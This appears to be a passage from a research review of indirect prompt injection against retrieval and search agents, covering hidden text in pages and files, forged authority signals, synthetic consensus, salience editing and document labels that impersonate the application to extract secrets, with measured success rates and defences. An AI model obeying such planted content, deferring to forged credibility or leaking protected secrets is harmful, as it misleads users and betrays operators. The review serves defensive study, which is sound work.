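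Guo and Wei also tested the defences on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages, with at most 105 pages from any one site. With the original commands, the ASR was 22.7 percent undefended and 4.3 percent with all defences. With adaptive commands, reworded to be harder to resist, the rates rose to 28.9 and 5.4 percent. The defences stopped about four fifths of the successful attacks in both cases, but the adaptive commands were a fairly mild test. Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the system's exact prompt to future work, and such an attacker could keep revising a page until an attack worked.

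Of the failures that remained after the defences, 49 percent involved commands in the visible body of the page. Neither cleaner can remove these, because the text isn't hidden and uses normal letters. The citation gate was the most effective single measure against this group, cutting it by 78 percent compared with no defence. Another 31 percent involved invisible or look-alike characters inside code samples, which the software preserved because changing a character can break the code. In the remaining 20 percent, the user's question resembled the planted task, so following the command looked like answering the user.

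### Do newer models follow hidden text?

The four models in OpenRAG-Soc date from 2024 or earlier, and three of them are small. Verma's *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (September 2025) tested Llama 4 Scout and the smaller Gemma 9B. Verma built 140 pairs of web pages that looked identical to a visitor and hid a command in one page of each pair. The models summarized each page in one paragraph, and annotators judged whether the command had visibly affected the summary, for example by changing its tone. Of the 140 pages with a hidden command, 41 led to an affected summary with Llama 4 Scout (29.3 percent) and 22 with Gemma 9B (15.7 percent).

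Verma used eight hiding methods, one per page. Metadata, comments and transparent elements accounted for all but two of the successes on both models. Accessibility labels and image descriptions never succeeded, although image descriptions were among the more effective methods in OpenRAG-Soc. Verma's models received the full source of each page as well as its visible text, so they could read comments, which Saxton's extractor had dropped. A ranking of methods from one system may therefore not apply to a system with a different extractor.

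Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested this influence directly. They took 100 injected commands from live websites, most of which hide such text from visitors, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, including models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT families. They gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

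| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the command | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Full markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

According to the researchers, markup contains signs that text was hidden, and removing the markup makes the same text look like an ordinary sentence. The result fits that explanation but does not prove it. Many runs with full markup or the raw response failed because the input was too long for the model, so the model could not follow any commands in those runs. The snapshots are better evidence because they caused few errors. But a snapshot made from a rendered page may leave out some of the hidden text, which would lower the rate at which models followed commands whether or not they noticed any signs. Small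 models were the most vulnerable, following 8 percent of the commands in plain text.

Other recent tests of hidden commands found similarly low success rates. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers removed the comments containing the commands. In Chen and colleagues' search-agent experiment, hidden commands succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases on average across thirteen models.

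Invisible characters need a separate test because the model must decode them before it can follow the instruction. Graves gave 30 trivia questions to five models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5), and each question contained an invisible instruction to reply with a different answer. With no tools and no explanation of the encoding, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1 percent of the time. When the models could run code, the rate was between 0 and 11 percent. It was high only when they could run code and were also told how to decode the characters. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in one of the two encodings tested, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent in the other.

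Graves put the decoding explanation in the system prompt, which someone who controls only a web page cannot edit, so the low figures are the relevant ones for ordinary retrieval. The high figures matter for agents that run code and load tool descriptions or plug-ins from strangers, where an attacker might be able to supply the explanation too. Graves's results look inconsistent with the 23.2 percent in OpenRAG-Soc, where the models were weaker and had no explanation, probably because the two studies tested different things. Guo and Wei's category seems to include readable words with invisible or look-alike characters mixed in, which a model can understand without decoding anything.

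### Hidden claims and hidden tasks

A model that resists hidden commands can still use hidden text in other ways. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a PDF of an algebra quiz with five visible problems. Its text layer also contained several commands and a sixth problem. Neither assistant visibly obeyed the commands, but both solved the sixth problem and remarked that it was not on the printed page. Howard ran each assistant only once with each version of the quiz, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

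*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. One test file was a company report with a hidden sentence claiming a security certification that the visible report never mentioned. Li extracted the text with a widely used program and asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 whether the organisation had gained any certification. All three repeated the false claim in all ten trials. When Li gave them text extracted from a clean version of the file, they answered correctly every time.

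These models are much newer than those in OpenRAG-Soc and did much worse. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, though, because Li told them to use only the extracted document, and nothing in it contradicted the claim. Search agents usually have other sources, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, hidden evidence succeeded in only 2.4 percent of cases on average. The risk is greatest when someone asks about a single file, such as a CV, an invoice or a supplier's report.

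Li also uploaded the file to the October 2026 versions of eight products and asked for a summary. The hidden claim misled the Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot chat assistants and the coding agents Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI in all ten trials. It misled the coding agent Claude Code in two trials, and never misled ChatGPT or Google's coding agent Antigravity. Results differed even between products from the same company, such as Claude and Claude Code, or Gemini and Antigravity. Li traced the difference between the coding agents to how they open a file. Those that accepted the output of a standard extractor repeated the claim, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file, inspected its parts and could find out that the sentence was hidden.

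A test with Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3-max repeated the hidden claim in every trial. Grok-4.6-xhigh never did, because it also had a vision model look at the rendered document. Changing how files are passed to the model may therefore protect against hidden claims more than switching models would.

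### Comparing what people see with what the model receives

A sanitiser relies on a list of known hiding methods, so an attacker can get past it with any method missing from the list. A more general check compares the extracted text with the text a person would see. Words that appear only in the extracted text must have been hidden, so the check works without identifying the method.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that detects hidden text in PDFs and web pages. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble commands to an AI system. For each one, it makes an image of the smallest area of the page where the passage should appear. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then reads the visible words from the image. If part of the passage is missing from the image, the tool reports the passage as hidden.

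Murray tried nine ways of hiding text, including undisplayed elements, tiny letters, text behind an image and fonts with altered letter shapes. The tool detected all nine in 26 specially made documents. It also flagged all 113 real documents with hidden commands that Murray had collected, most of them CVs and research papers, and none of six with visible commands. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, it wrongly flagged three, a false positive rate of 0.092 percent, and flagged no others.

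That rate is so low partly because the tool compares only passages that already look like commands. Hidden praise for a product, or a hidden claim about a certification, would probably never be compared. Comparing every passage would close this gap, but it would take longer and OCR mistakes would cause many more false alarms. The tool already averaged 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

The comparison has to happen before the system reduces a document to plain text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) demonstrated this with 29,322 artificial PDFs, a third of which contained hidden commands. PromptGuard, a detector given only the extracted text, found 25 percent of the infected files in the test set. A detector that also used the structure of the PDF, such as where and how the text was drawn, missed only two of 973 infected files and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 clean ones.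 But its training data included the same hiding methods as the test set, and a trained detector can fail on unfamiliar methods, just as a list of known methods can. When the researchers excluded from training the method that spreads a message across the first letters of lines or words, the detector ranked the infected file above its clean twin only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

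Li's defence, Prism, mostly uses neither lists nor training. The published standard for Office files determines whether a sentence is visible and how a number appears, so Prism calculates what a person would see and passes only that text to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document. The standard does not fix the layout of floating boxes and slides, so for these Prism renders the document with two programs, has a vision model read both images and reports any disagreement. This takes about 12 seconds, and nearly every presentation needs it.

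Prism recovered the visible content in all of Li's original attacks and in 28 new files. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 gave the attacker's answer in all 84 trials on the new files with ordinary extraction, and in none with Prism. Prism can also run as a checker beside an existing extractor, and in that mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6 percent). The comparison also detects visible text that an extractor drops, which a sanitiser cannot do because it only deletes text. Li found 12 places in Office files where at least one common extractor drops such text. In one test, the lost text was a footer with the maximum safe pressure of a pump.

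The hardest cases are those where it is unclear whether text counts as visible. Half-point type is on the page, but nobody can read it. In Li's tests, it got past both the calculation and a version of the rendering check that read a PDF's text layer instead of the image. Murray had to blur faint areas of the image because OCR could read off-white letters on a white background that a person would miss. Rendering programs can also display the same file differently. In one of Li's examples, a floating box containing the word "not" may or may not land in the middle of a sentence about whether a contract is valid. Prism can report the ambiguity, but it cannot determine which version the reader saw.

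Some text is hidden for good reasons, and an operator also has to decide how to handle it. In Li's sample of real files, 71 percent of presentations had speaker notes, and a user who asks for a summary of a talk may well want them included. An image description may be the only information a text-based model gets about a chart. Deleting everything a sighted reader cannot see makes the system safer but makes some of its answers worse. Keeping the text and labeling it as hidden would preserve the information, but the model would have to judge how much to trust it.

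Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text also fails to detect a payload in plain view, because the two versions agree. A false claim in the main text of a well-designed page will pass every such check, and whether it reaches the user's answer then depends on whether the model treats the page as credible.

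## Do models believe a source because it looks trustworthy?

An attacker can forge signs of a good source, such as the name of a ministry, a professor's credentials or a table of statistics, which may lead the model to give a claim more weight. An attacker's page can also imitate the labels the application itself uses to mark a document as official or verified, and the model may then treat the attacker's words as if the application's developer had written them.

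### Relevance mattered more than style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested how models choose between real web pages that disagree. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and collected paragraphs from Google results that supported each answer. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer using only that text. They showed each pair in both orders, and a paragraph's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model chose that paragraph's answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant v1, LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5 and WizardLM v1.2.

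The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding a polite closing line. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised the win rate, even when they barely changed the content.

This result is about prose style and doesn't show that models ignore who wrote a page. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so the models often had no publisher to judge. The researchers also found that asking a model how convincing it finds a paragraph is nearly useless, because its ratings had little relation to which paragraphs swayed it. An operator who wants to know what sways a model therefore has to test it.

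### Institutional names and author labels

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the names of sources directly. They invented both the facts and the sources, so that nothing a model had learned in training could settle the question. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or company, and chose between the two values. The researchers measured how much the choice shifted when they attributed each table to a source:

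SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model picks the value in table A, and SP is the source preference. A positive SP means that table A's source helped its value more than the other source helped the competing value.

One study tested 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on 7,440 pairs of tables. All the models preferred a claim with any source to a claim marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles made only a small difference, which suggests that an attacker may gain more by inventing an institute than by inventing a professor.

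None of these agencies or newspapers exists, so the models' preferences depended only on how the names sounded and the details the prompt gave about each source. Anyone can invent such a name. But the test forced the model to choose between two equally plausible values and did not let it reason before answering. The ranking stayed mostly the same when the researchers added an option not to answer. The source may still matter less when one claim is implausible or the model can already answer without the sources.

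The names of real sources can influence models even more. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences among real-world sources sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple instructions often failed to remove these preferences.

Labels can also change which documents a model cites. In a Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave models ten documents per question and told them whether a human or a language model had written each one, then swapped the labels without changing the documents. Adding author labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18 percent, and the models favoured documents labelled as human-written. For example, Llama 3 8B's citation precision was 45.4 percent when the useful documents were truthfully labelled "LLM" and 57.2 percent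 when the same documents were labelled "Human".

Swapping the labels barely changed the answers. On the Natural Questions collection, the share of correct answers changed by at most 2.8 percentage points. The labels therefore affected which document the model credited much more than what it told the user. The other two models were GPT-4 (the original March 2023 version) and Mistral 7B, and all three are old.

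Newer models also defer to sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a short note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. The note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the correct answers in GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and five open models (Gemma-4-26B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-27B and the 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.1), but it did not increase wrong answers in the eighth model tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro. In all five open models, a hedged note had the least effect and a "verified" one had the most. In most models, the note had more influence than a user who claimed expertise, so training a model not to flatter its users may not fix this weakness.

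The note was part of the prompt, though, and nothing contradicted it. The model has more reason to doubt the same words on a web page.

Deferring to a source can be reasonable, since a claim from a reliable source is better evidence than one from an unreliable source. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt stated how often a source was right, and the source then backed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the source.

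| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma responded most to the stated reliability score, which is sensible if the score is accurate but would also make Gemma the easiest model to exploit if an attacker could set it. Qwen followed good and bad sources about equally often, so a forged score would be of little use to an attacker, but an accurate one would not help the user either.

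### Repetition can outweigh a good name

Schuster and colleagues also tested a government agency's claim against an opposing claim repeated by social media users. When two users each supplied an identical table, all 13 models switched to the users' claim, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The shift was almost as large, at 30.0 points, when the same user supplied the table twice. But when the researchers attributed a single table to both users, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the government's claim.

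The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and much less to the number of people who supported the claim. This makes synthetic consensus harder to defend against, because an attacker may not need convincing independent sources. However, software can easily remove exact copies, and the experiment did not test pages that make the same claim in different words.

Telling models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B and adding a prompt about credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government sources were set against social media.

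Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave models health questions together with helpful, harmful or deliberately deceptive documents. The deceptive documents made answers much less accurate, but models could stay accurate when helpful documents were also present. The researchers did not vary signs of credibility separately, so the result doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the documents looking trustworthy.

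### Impossible statistics

A source can also look rigorous because of its numbers. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others, and the model had to settle on a figure. The researchers measured the dissenter's influence as

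SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenter's figure and c is the average of the others. An index of 0 means that the model followed the majority, and 1 means that it followed the dissenter.

In some versions, the dissenter's statistics were impossible. One version gave a 95 percent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 observations. For a share near one half, the correct width would be about 2 × 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,400), or four percentage points. Adding valid statistics to a description of the dissenter's method increased the dissenter's influence, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74 percent as much.

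When the six models reviewed the claim by itself, each identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. In the thread, however, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12 to 29 percent of cases, and often endorsed the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval suspicious, then gave an estimate of 52 to 55 percent, much closer to the dissenter's 49 than to the others' roughly 82 (an index of 0.82 to 0.91).

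In the marketing scenario, however, the models rarely spotted an impossible p-value even when they reviewed it alone, so they seem to have lacked the ability to catch it. Technical jargon from the wrong field gave the dissenter almost no extra influence, so a forger has to imitate a plausible method.

Pradhan and Goley then added a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that prompts make models more sceptical in general but do not help them tell good statistics from bad. Their results for GPT-5.4 are more encouraging, since the checklist lowered its index by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's index fell by 0.45 for impossible statistics and 0.30 for valid ones, and Qwen 32B trusted both kinds more. An operator would also rarely know in advance which errors to list.

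### Page text and product choices

Sellers have an obvious commercial motive for these attacks. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked AI search products for recommendations. Bing Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0 percent of the time before the researchers added their attack text and 59.4 percent afterwards. It recommended real cameras from established brands 57.9 percent of the time both before and after.

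The most effective attacks on search products contained commands, so this increase does not measure credibility. The variants without commands are more relevant here. In some cases, addressing the model and praising the product was enough. In tests of plugins, outside tools that a model can choose to call, ordinary praise did not work but wildly exaggerated claims did. When the planted text closely matched the wording of the user's request, the attacker's camera was the only product in 36 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 9 percent otherwise. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' earlier finding that relevance to the question is what sways a model.

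Sellers who attack each other can all end up worse off. Nestaas and colleagues found that each seller gained by adding attack text, whatever the others did, but total recommendations fell as more sellers added it. Claude 3 Opus, which they used through the search product Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers reported the problem in March 2024 and Microsoft then added protections to Bing. The test queries also told the search products to look at the researchers' own site, whereas a real attacker would have to get a site into the results by other means.

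### True statements with misleading prominence

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent using only true statements. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that take several searches, each depending on what the agent found in the last one. One example asks which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The correct answer is idarucizumab. A page was edited so that true statements about warfarin, a different blood thinner, were more prominent than the relevant ones. The agent continued with warfarin instead of Pradaxa's active ingredient and answered "vitamin K", which reverses warfarin.

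The researchers describe the agent's choice between candidates with a simple score:

B(e) = α × R(e) + β × S(e)

R is how relevant candidate e is to the question, S is how prominent it is in the text, and α and β are the weights the model gives to relevance and prominence. The agent picks the wrong candidate when α × ΔR < β × ΔS, where ΔR is the right candidate's lead in relevance and ΔS is the wrong one's lead in prominence. This is meant as a working description, not as an account of what happens inside a model. It predicts that wrong candidates are easier to promote when they are nearly as relevant as the right one, and the results fit that prediction. The attack succeeded 95.8 percent of the time when the wrong candidate had the same kind of relationship to the subject as the right one, and 68.8 percent of the time when the relationship was more distant.

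Overall, GPT-5.1 searched for a wrong candidate after reading an edited page in 120 of 144 cases (83.3 percent) and gave a wrong final answer in 91 (63.2 percent). With a real retriever that returned three documents, it searched for a wrong candidate in 75.0 percent of cases. The same pages misled other models in the same type of agent 48.2 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) to 64.5 percent (Qwen3-Max) of the time.

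These rates probably overstate the danger for ordinary questions. The researchers chose questions with plausible wrong candidates, and their attacker could watch the agent's searches and revise the page up to six times. An automated check enforced the rule against false statements, but it preserved the facts 97 percent of the time at the setting they used, so a few edits may have broken the rule. Apparent relevance again mattered more than presentation. The most important type of edit added a true sentence connecting the wrong candidate to the subject. Removing this type lowered the success rate by 25 points, twice as much as removing edits that moved text to a more prominent position.

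Defences that look for commands or false claims do little against this attack, which contains neither. A prompt-injection filter left the rate at 82.6 percent, and a check that the documents supported the answer left it at 83.0 percent. The researchers' own defence, Salience Normalization, removes differences in prominence before the model reads the page. It shuffles the sentences, strips formatting, deletes words that express certainty or doubt, and weakens phrases that assert a strong relationship. This cut the rate to 15.3 percent, or 23.6 percent against an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked, and took less than 50 milliseconds per document.

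Accuracy on unedited pages fell from 100 to 94.4 percent. Having a model summarise each page did much worse, with a 39.6 percent attack rate and 77.8 percent accuracy. But the accuracy test may understate how much the defence damages a page, because each question has a single factual answer. A word like "reportedly" can be crucial in a medical article, and an argument may make no sense once its sentences are out of order.

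### Documents that imitate the application's labels

In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, Zhu (2026) studied text that poses as part of the application. Software combines the developer's text and the retrieved documents into one prompt. If both contain labels about status or permissions in ordinary language, the model may not keep track of which labels came from where. An attacker can therefore make a label in a document look like the developer's. The label only describes the document, for instance as official or as approved for exact quotation, and does not order the model to do anything.

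Zhu placed made-up secrets, such as imitation passwords and access keys, in documents and told the models not to reveal them. The unsafe disclosure rate (UDR) is the share of answers that reproduced all or part of a secret. To find the effect of the forged label, Zhu subtracted the rate for the same task with the safety instruction but no attack:

Lift = UDR(attack) − UDR(defended baseline)

Most conditions had 200 samples. The main comparison was between forged labels and conventional injected commands on six models. The table gives average disclosure rates in percent.

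| Model | Forged labels | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0 | 13.25 |

The high disclosure rates have to be compared with the baseline rates. DeepSeek V4 Flash disclosed the secret about 60 percent of the time without any attack, so the forged labels added about 30 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case, because its baseline was zero and the forged labels account for the whole 20.5 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted almost every attack. Its 1.2 percent rate amounts to two or three disclosures per 200 samples, too few to conclude that labels work better than commands on this model.

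The user's request had a large effect. Models asked for a summary or diagnosis could often help without repeating the secret. When the user insisted on an exact copy, forged labels raised the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the secret from 0.5 to 28.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate from 53.0 to 91.5 percent. The attack therefore seems to work best when it gives the model a reason to do what the user has already asked.

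The meaning of the label mattered too. On Qwen3.5-397B, the baseline rate in this test was 68.0 percent. The rate rose to 91.5 percent with a label permitting disclosure and to 85.5 percent with one claiming administrative authority, but was only 69.0 percent with a nonsense label.

One comparison weakens Zhu's explanation. Text that gave weak permission to quote, without the imitation metadata, added 17.5 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 36.0 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the full forged labels added 20.5 and 29.8, respectively. Much of the effect may therefore come from the permission itself, whether or not it looks like part of the application.

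Forged labels have a clearer advantage over commands when a filter is in place. A detector built on DeepSeek flagged 72.9 percent of the commands but only 2.0 percent of the forged labels. Labels led DeepSeek V4 Pro to disclose the secret in 20.2 percent of cases, compared with 7.1 percent for commands, counting only attacks that got past this detector. A detector built on Gemini did much better, catching 68.2 percent of the labels and every command.

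Retrieval can accidentally disrupt the attack. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the attack's highest success rate was 47.0 percent with a retriever that used embeddings and 3.0 percent with one that matched keywords in separate paragraphs. Zhu suggests that splitting the document separated the label from the secret. In one test with a standard retrieval framework, Gemini 3.1 Pro Low never disclosed the secret, but in a rerun it did so in 22.5 percent of cases with one label and 29.0 percent with another. Small differences between single runs on that model are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

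### Keeping system labels apart from document text

One remedy is to tell the model which labels to trust. Zhu compared several ways of doing this on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where attacks succeeded 20.67 percent of the time with the original prompt. A general warning lowered the rate to 13.17 percent, and marking the documents as untrusted lowered it to 4.00 percent. Placing trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate structured fields lowered it to zero. Stating that labels inside documents cannot change the system's policy lowered it to 0.17 percent. In a related test, this last method also reduced the success rate of attacks that used ordinary commands instead of forged labels, from 31.6 to 0.1 percent.

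Explicit separation did not protect every model. With the embedding-based retriever, it left disclosure at 20.5 percent on Qwen3.5-397B, 75.5 percent on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 91.5 percent on GLM-4.7. A general warning raised the average disclosure rate on Qwen3.5-397B from 85.4 to 93.5 percent, perhaps because the warning drew attention to the secret.

Removing the secret before building the prompt worked on both models Zhu tried, because a model cannot copy what it never receives. False claims cannot be removed the same way, because software would first have to identify them. Zhu's experiments also measured only disclosure, so they do not show whether a forged "verified" label would make a model treat a claim about a product as true.

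### Does the model mistake who is speaking?

Ye and colleagues hypothesize that role confusion occurs because style outweighs role tags, which could explain why forged labels work. In one experiment, they planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. It succeeded 61 percent of the time, but only 10 percent when they kept the argument and removed the characteristic style. In another, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file. Commands that the model represented as least like user text succeeded 2 percent of the time, while those it represented as most like user text succeeded 70 percent of the time. Stating in the planted text that it came from the user could shift this representation.

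Zhu tested a related idea by placing the same claim of authority in different parts of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low clearly distinguished between system text and documents, disclosing the secret in 87.0 percent of cases when the claim was in the system text and never when it was in a document. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed it in 15.0 percent of cases when the claim was in the system text and 25.0 percent when it was in a document, but never when the document presented the claim as a quotation. Role confusion therefore looks more like a weakness of some models than a universal property.

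Even where the hypothesis holds, it explains little about why a model would prefer one web page to another. A ministry's page and an anonymous forum post both reach the model as tool output, so a model could correctly identify the role of each and still trust the ministry more. Ye and colleagues also measured whether models complied with requests, not whether they believed factual claims.

Kumar and Chopra tested trust in sources more directly. They compared a model's internal activity with and without a source's endorsement to find a direction associated with the endorsement, then removed that direction while the model answered. They did the same for endorsements by users. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with false source notes by 69.6 percentage points and with false user claims by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source notes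 by 10.8 points and with the user claims by 41.6. GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B showed the same pattern, so deferring to a source and agreeing with a user seem to be at least partly separate processes in these models.

The apparent strength of the evidence may also matter more than the channel it arrives through. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that false claims were especially persuasive when they appeared as the official result of a lookup tool, but that most models were persuaded nearly as much when a user said the tool had given the same answer. Teaching a model to recognise exactly where each piece of text came from would therefore help against forged labels, but the model would probably keep much of its trust in an invented ministry.

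## Does combining hidden content with forged credibility raise attack success?

No published experiment answers this question directly, because none has compared all four conditions needed to measure whether hiding and forgery strengthen each other: neither technique, hidden text alone, forged credibility alone, and both together. Researchers have tested hidden text and forged credibility separately, in one case on the same models and questions, and have also combined several credibility signals.

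### The four conditions

Suppose researchers show an agent the same false claim in four ways:

- **Neither:** in plain view on an ordinary page.
- **Hidden only:** hidden on an ordinary page.
- **Credibility only:** in plain view on a page with forged signs of authority.
- **Both:** hidden on a page with the same forged signs.

The interaction between hiding and forgery is

Interaction = ASR(both) − ASR(hidden only) − ASR(credibility only) + ASR(neither)

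The interaction between hidden content and forged credibility is how much forged credibility adds to attack success when the claim is hidden, minus how much it adds when the claim is visible. A positive result means that each deception adds more when the other is present, and a negative result means that it adds less.

Suppose an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time with neither technique, 4 percent with hidden content alone and 20 percent with forged credibility alone. If the combined attack succeeds 30 percent of the time, the interaction is 30 − 4 − 20 + 10 = 16 points. If it succeeds 14 percent of the time, the interaction is zero, because forged credibility adds ten points whether or not the claim is hidden. In that case, the combination does worse than forged credibility alone, so an attacker who wants the highest success rate would leave the claim visible and would hide it only to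 keep people from noticing.

Researchers can easily omit the "neither" condition or use a clean page for it. A clean page doesn't contain the claim, so its success rate should be about zero. Using zero in the second case would give 14 − 4 − 20 + 0 = −10, and the researchers would report interference that doesn't exist.

The test also needs many questions. With 44 questions per condition and success rates near 20 percent, the 95 percent margin of error for the interaction is about 1.96 × √(4 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 44), or 24 percentage points, if the answers are independent. Using the same questions in all four conditions can narrow the margin, but a study of that size would still be too small to detect most interactions in a single model.

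### What SearchGEO tested

The SearchGEO experiment by Chen and colleagues has more of the parts needed to test whether the combination raises attack success than any other experiment. Thirteen models answered eleven questions on each of four subjects (health, finance, consumer IT and law), once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 4,004 cases.

The researchers planted their items among real Google results saved for each question. The agent's first search always returned the planted items, and follow-up searches on the same topic could return them too. Searches further from the topic went to live Google and returned no planted items. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to get into the results. About 30 percent of the saved Google results contained only a snippet, so the planted items probably faced weaker competition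 than they would on the real web.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted material. People then reviewed all 264 files and removed repeated phrases, real product names, and hedges that weakened the attacker's claim. GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers, and counted a recommendation as an endorsement even if it came with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's judgments of its own answers and agreed with all of them. After the researchers corrected one label, none of the 572 clean runs endorsed the attacker's product.

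| Attack | Planted results | Successes in 572 cases | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 1 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Hidden evidence | 1 | 14 | 2.4% |
| Snippet mismatch | 1 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 81 | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | 3 | 142 | 24.8% |
| Authority with citation chain | 3 | 213 | 37.2% |

Forged credibility clearly worked better than hidden text here, at 14.2 percent versus 2.4 percent, but it's less clear why. Both attacks used one planted result, but the forged source made its claim in the snippet and throughout the page, while the hidden evidence sat in a few carriers on an otherwise neutral page. Some of the gap could therefore come from how much of the result was about the product. The printed example of hidden text also still has the page's markup around it. If the agents saw that markup, it may have made the hidden text less effective, since Khodayari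 and colleagues found that models follow fewer commands when the markup is present.

The topic mattered too. The citation chain succeeded in 65.7 percent of consumer IT cases and 18.2 percent of finance cases.

### The closest result to an interaction

SearchGEO comes closest to testing this interaction when it compares hidden commands (2.3 percent) with hidden evidence (18.2 percent) on Gemini 3 Flash. This comparison changes the payload while keeping it hidden, which is part of what an interaction test would do.

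The evidence version of the payload differed in two ways, because it was a statement instead of an order and could also include its own credibility signal. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the hidden text attributes the product's success to a cohort study with thousands of participants. Such a payload arguably already combines hidden content with forged credibility, with the forgery hidden as well. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test a hidden claim with no study behind it, and visible versions of both claims.

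The success counts are also small. If the two versions were equally effective, a gap as large as one success against eight would appear about 3 percent of the time. That is modest evidence, because this was the largest gap among the thirteen models. The gaps on the other twelve were tiny, although hidden evidence never did worse than hidden commands.

No SearchGEO condition pairs hidden text with a source made to look institutional.

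### Has anyone else tested the combination?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of agents that search the web and write answers or reports. They sort the attacks into 19 classes, including one for hidden instructions in retrieved pages and another for forged credibility, but none for the two combined. Another class covers sites that show one page to AI agents and a different page to people, but none of the 34 studies specifically examined such sites. The review may have missed studies, and it covers work only up to September 2026.

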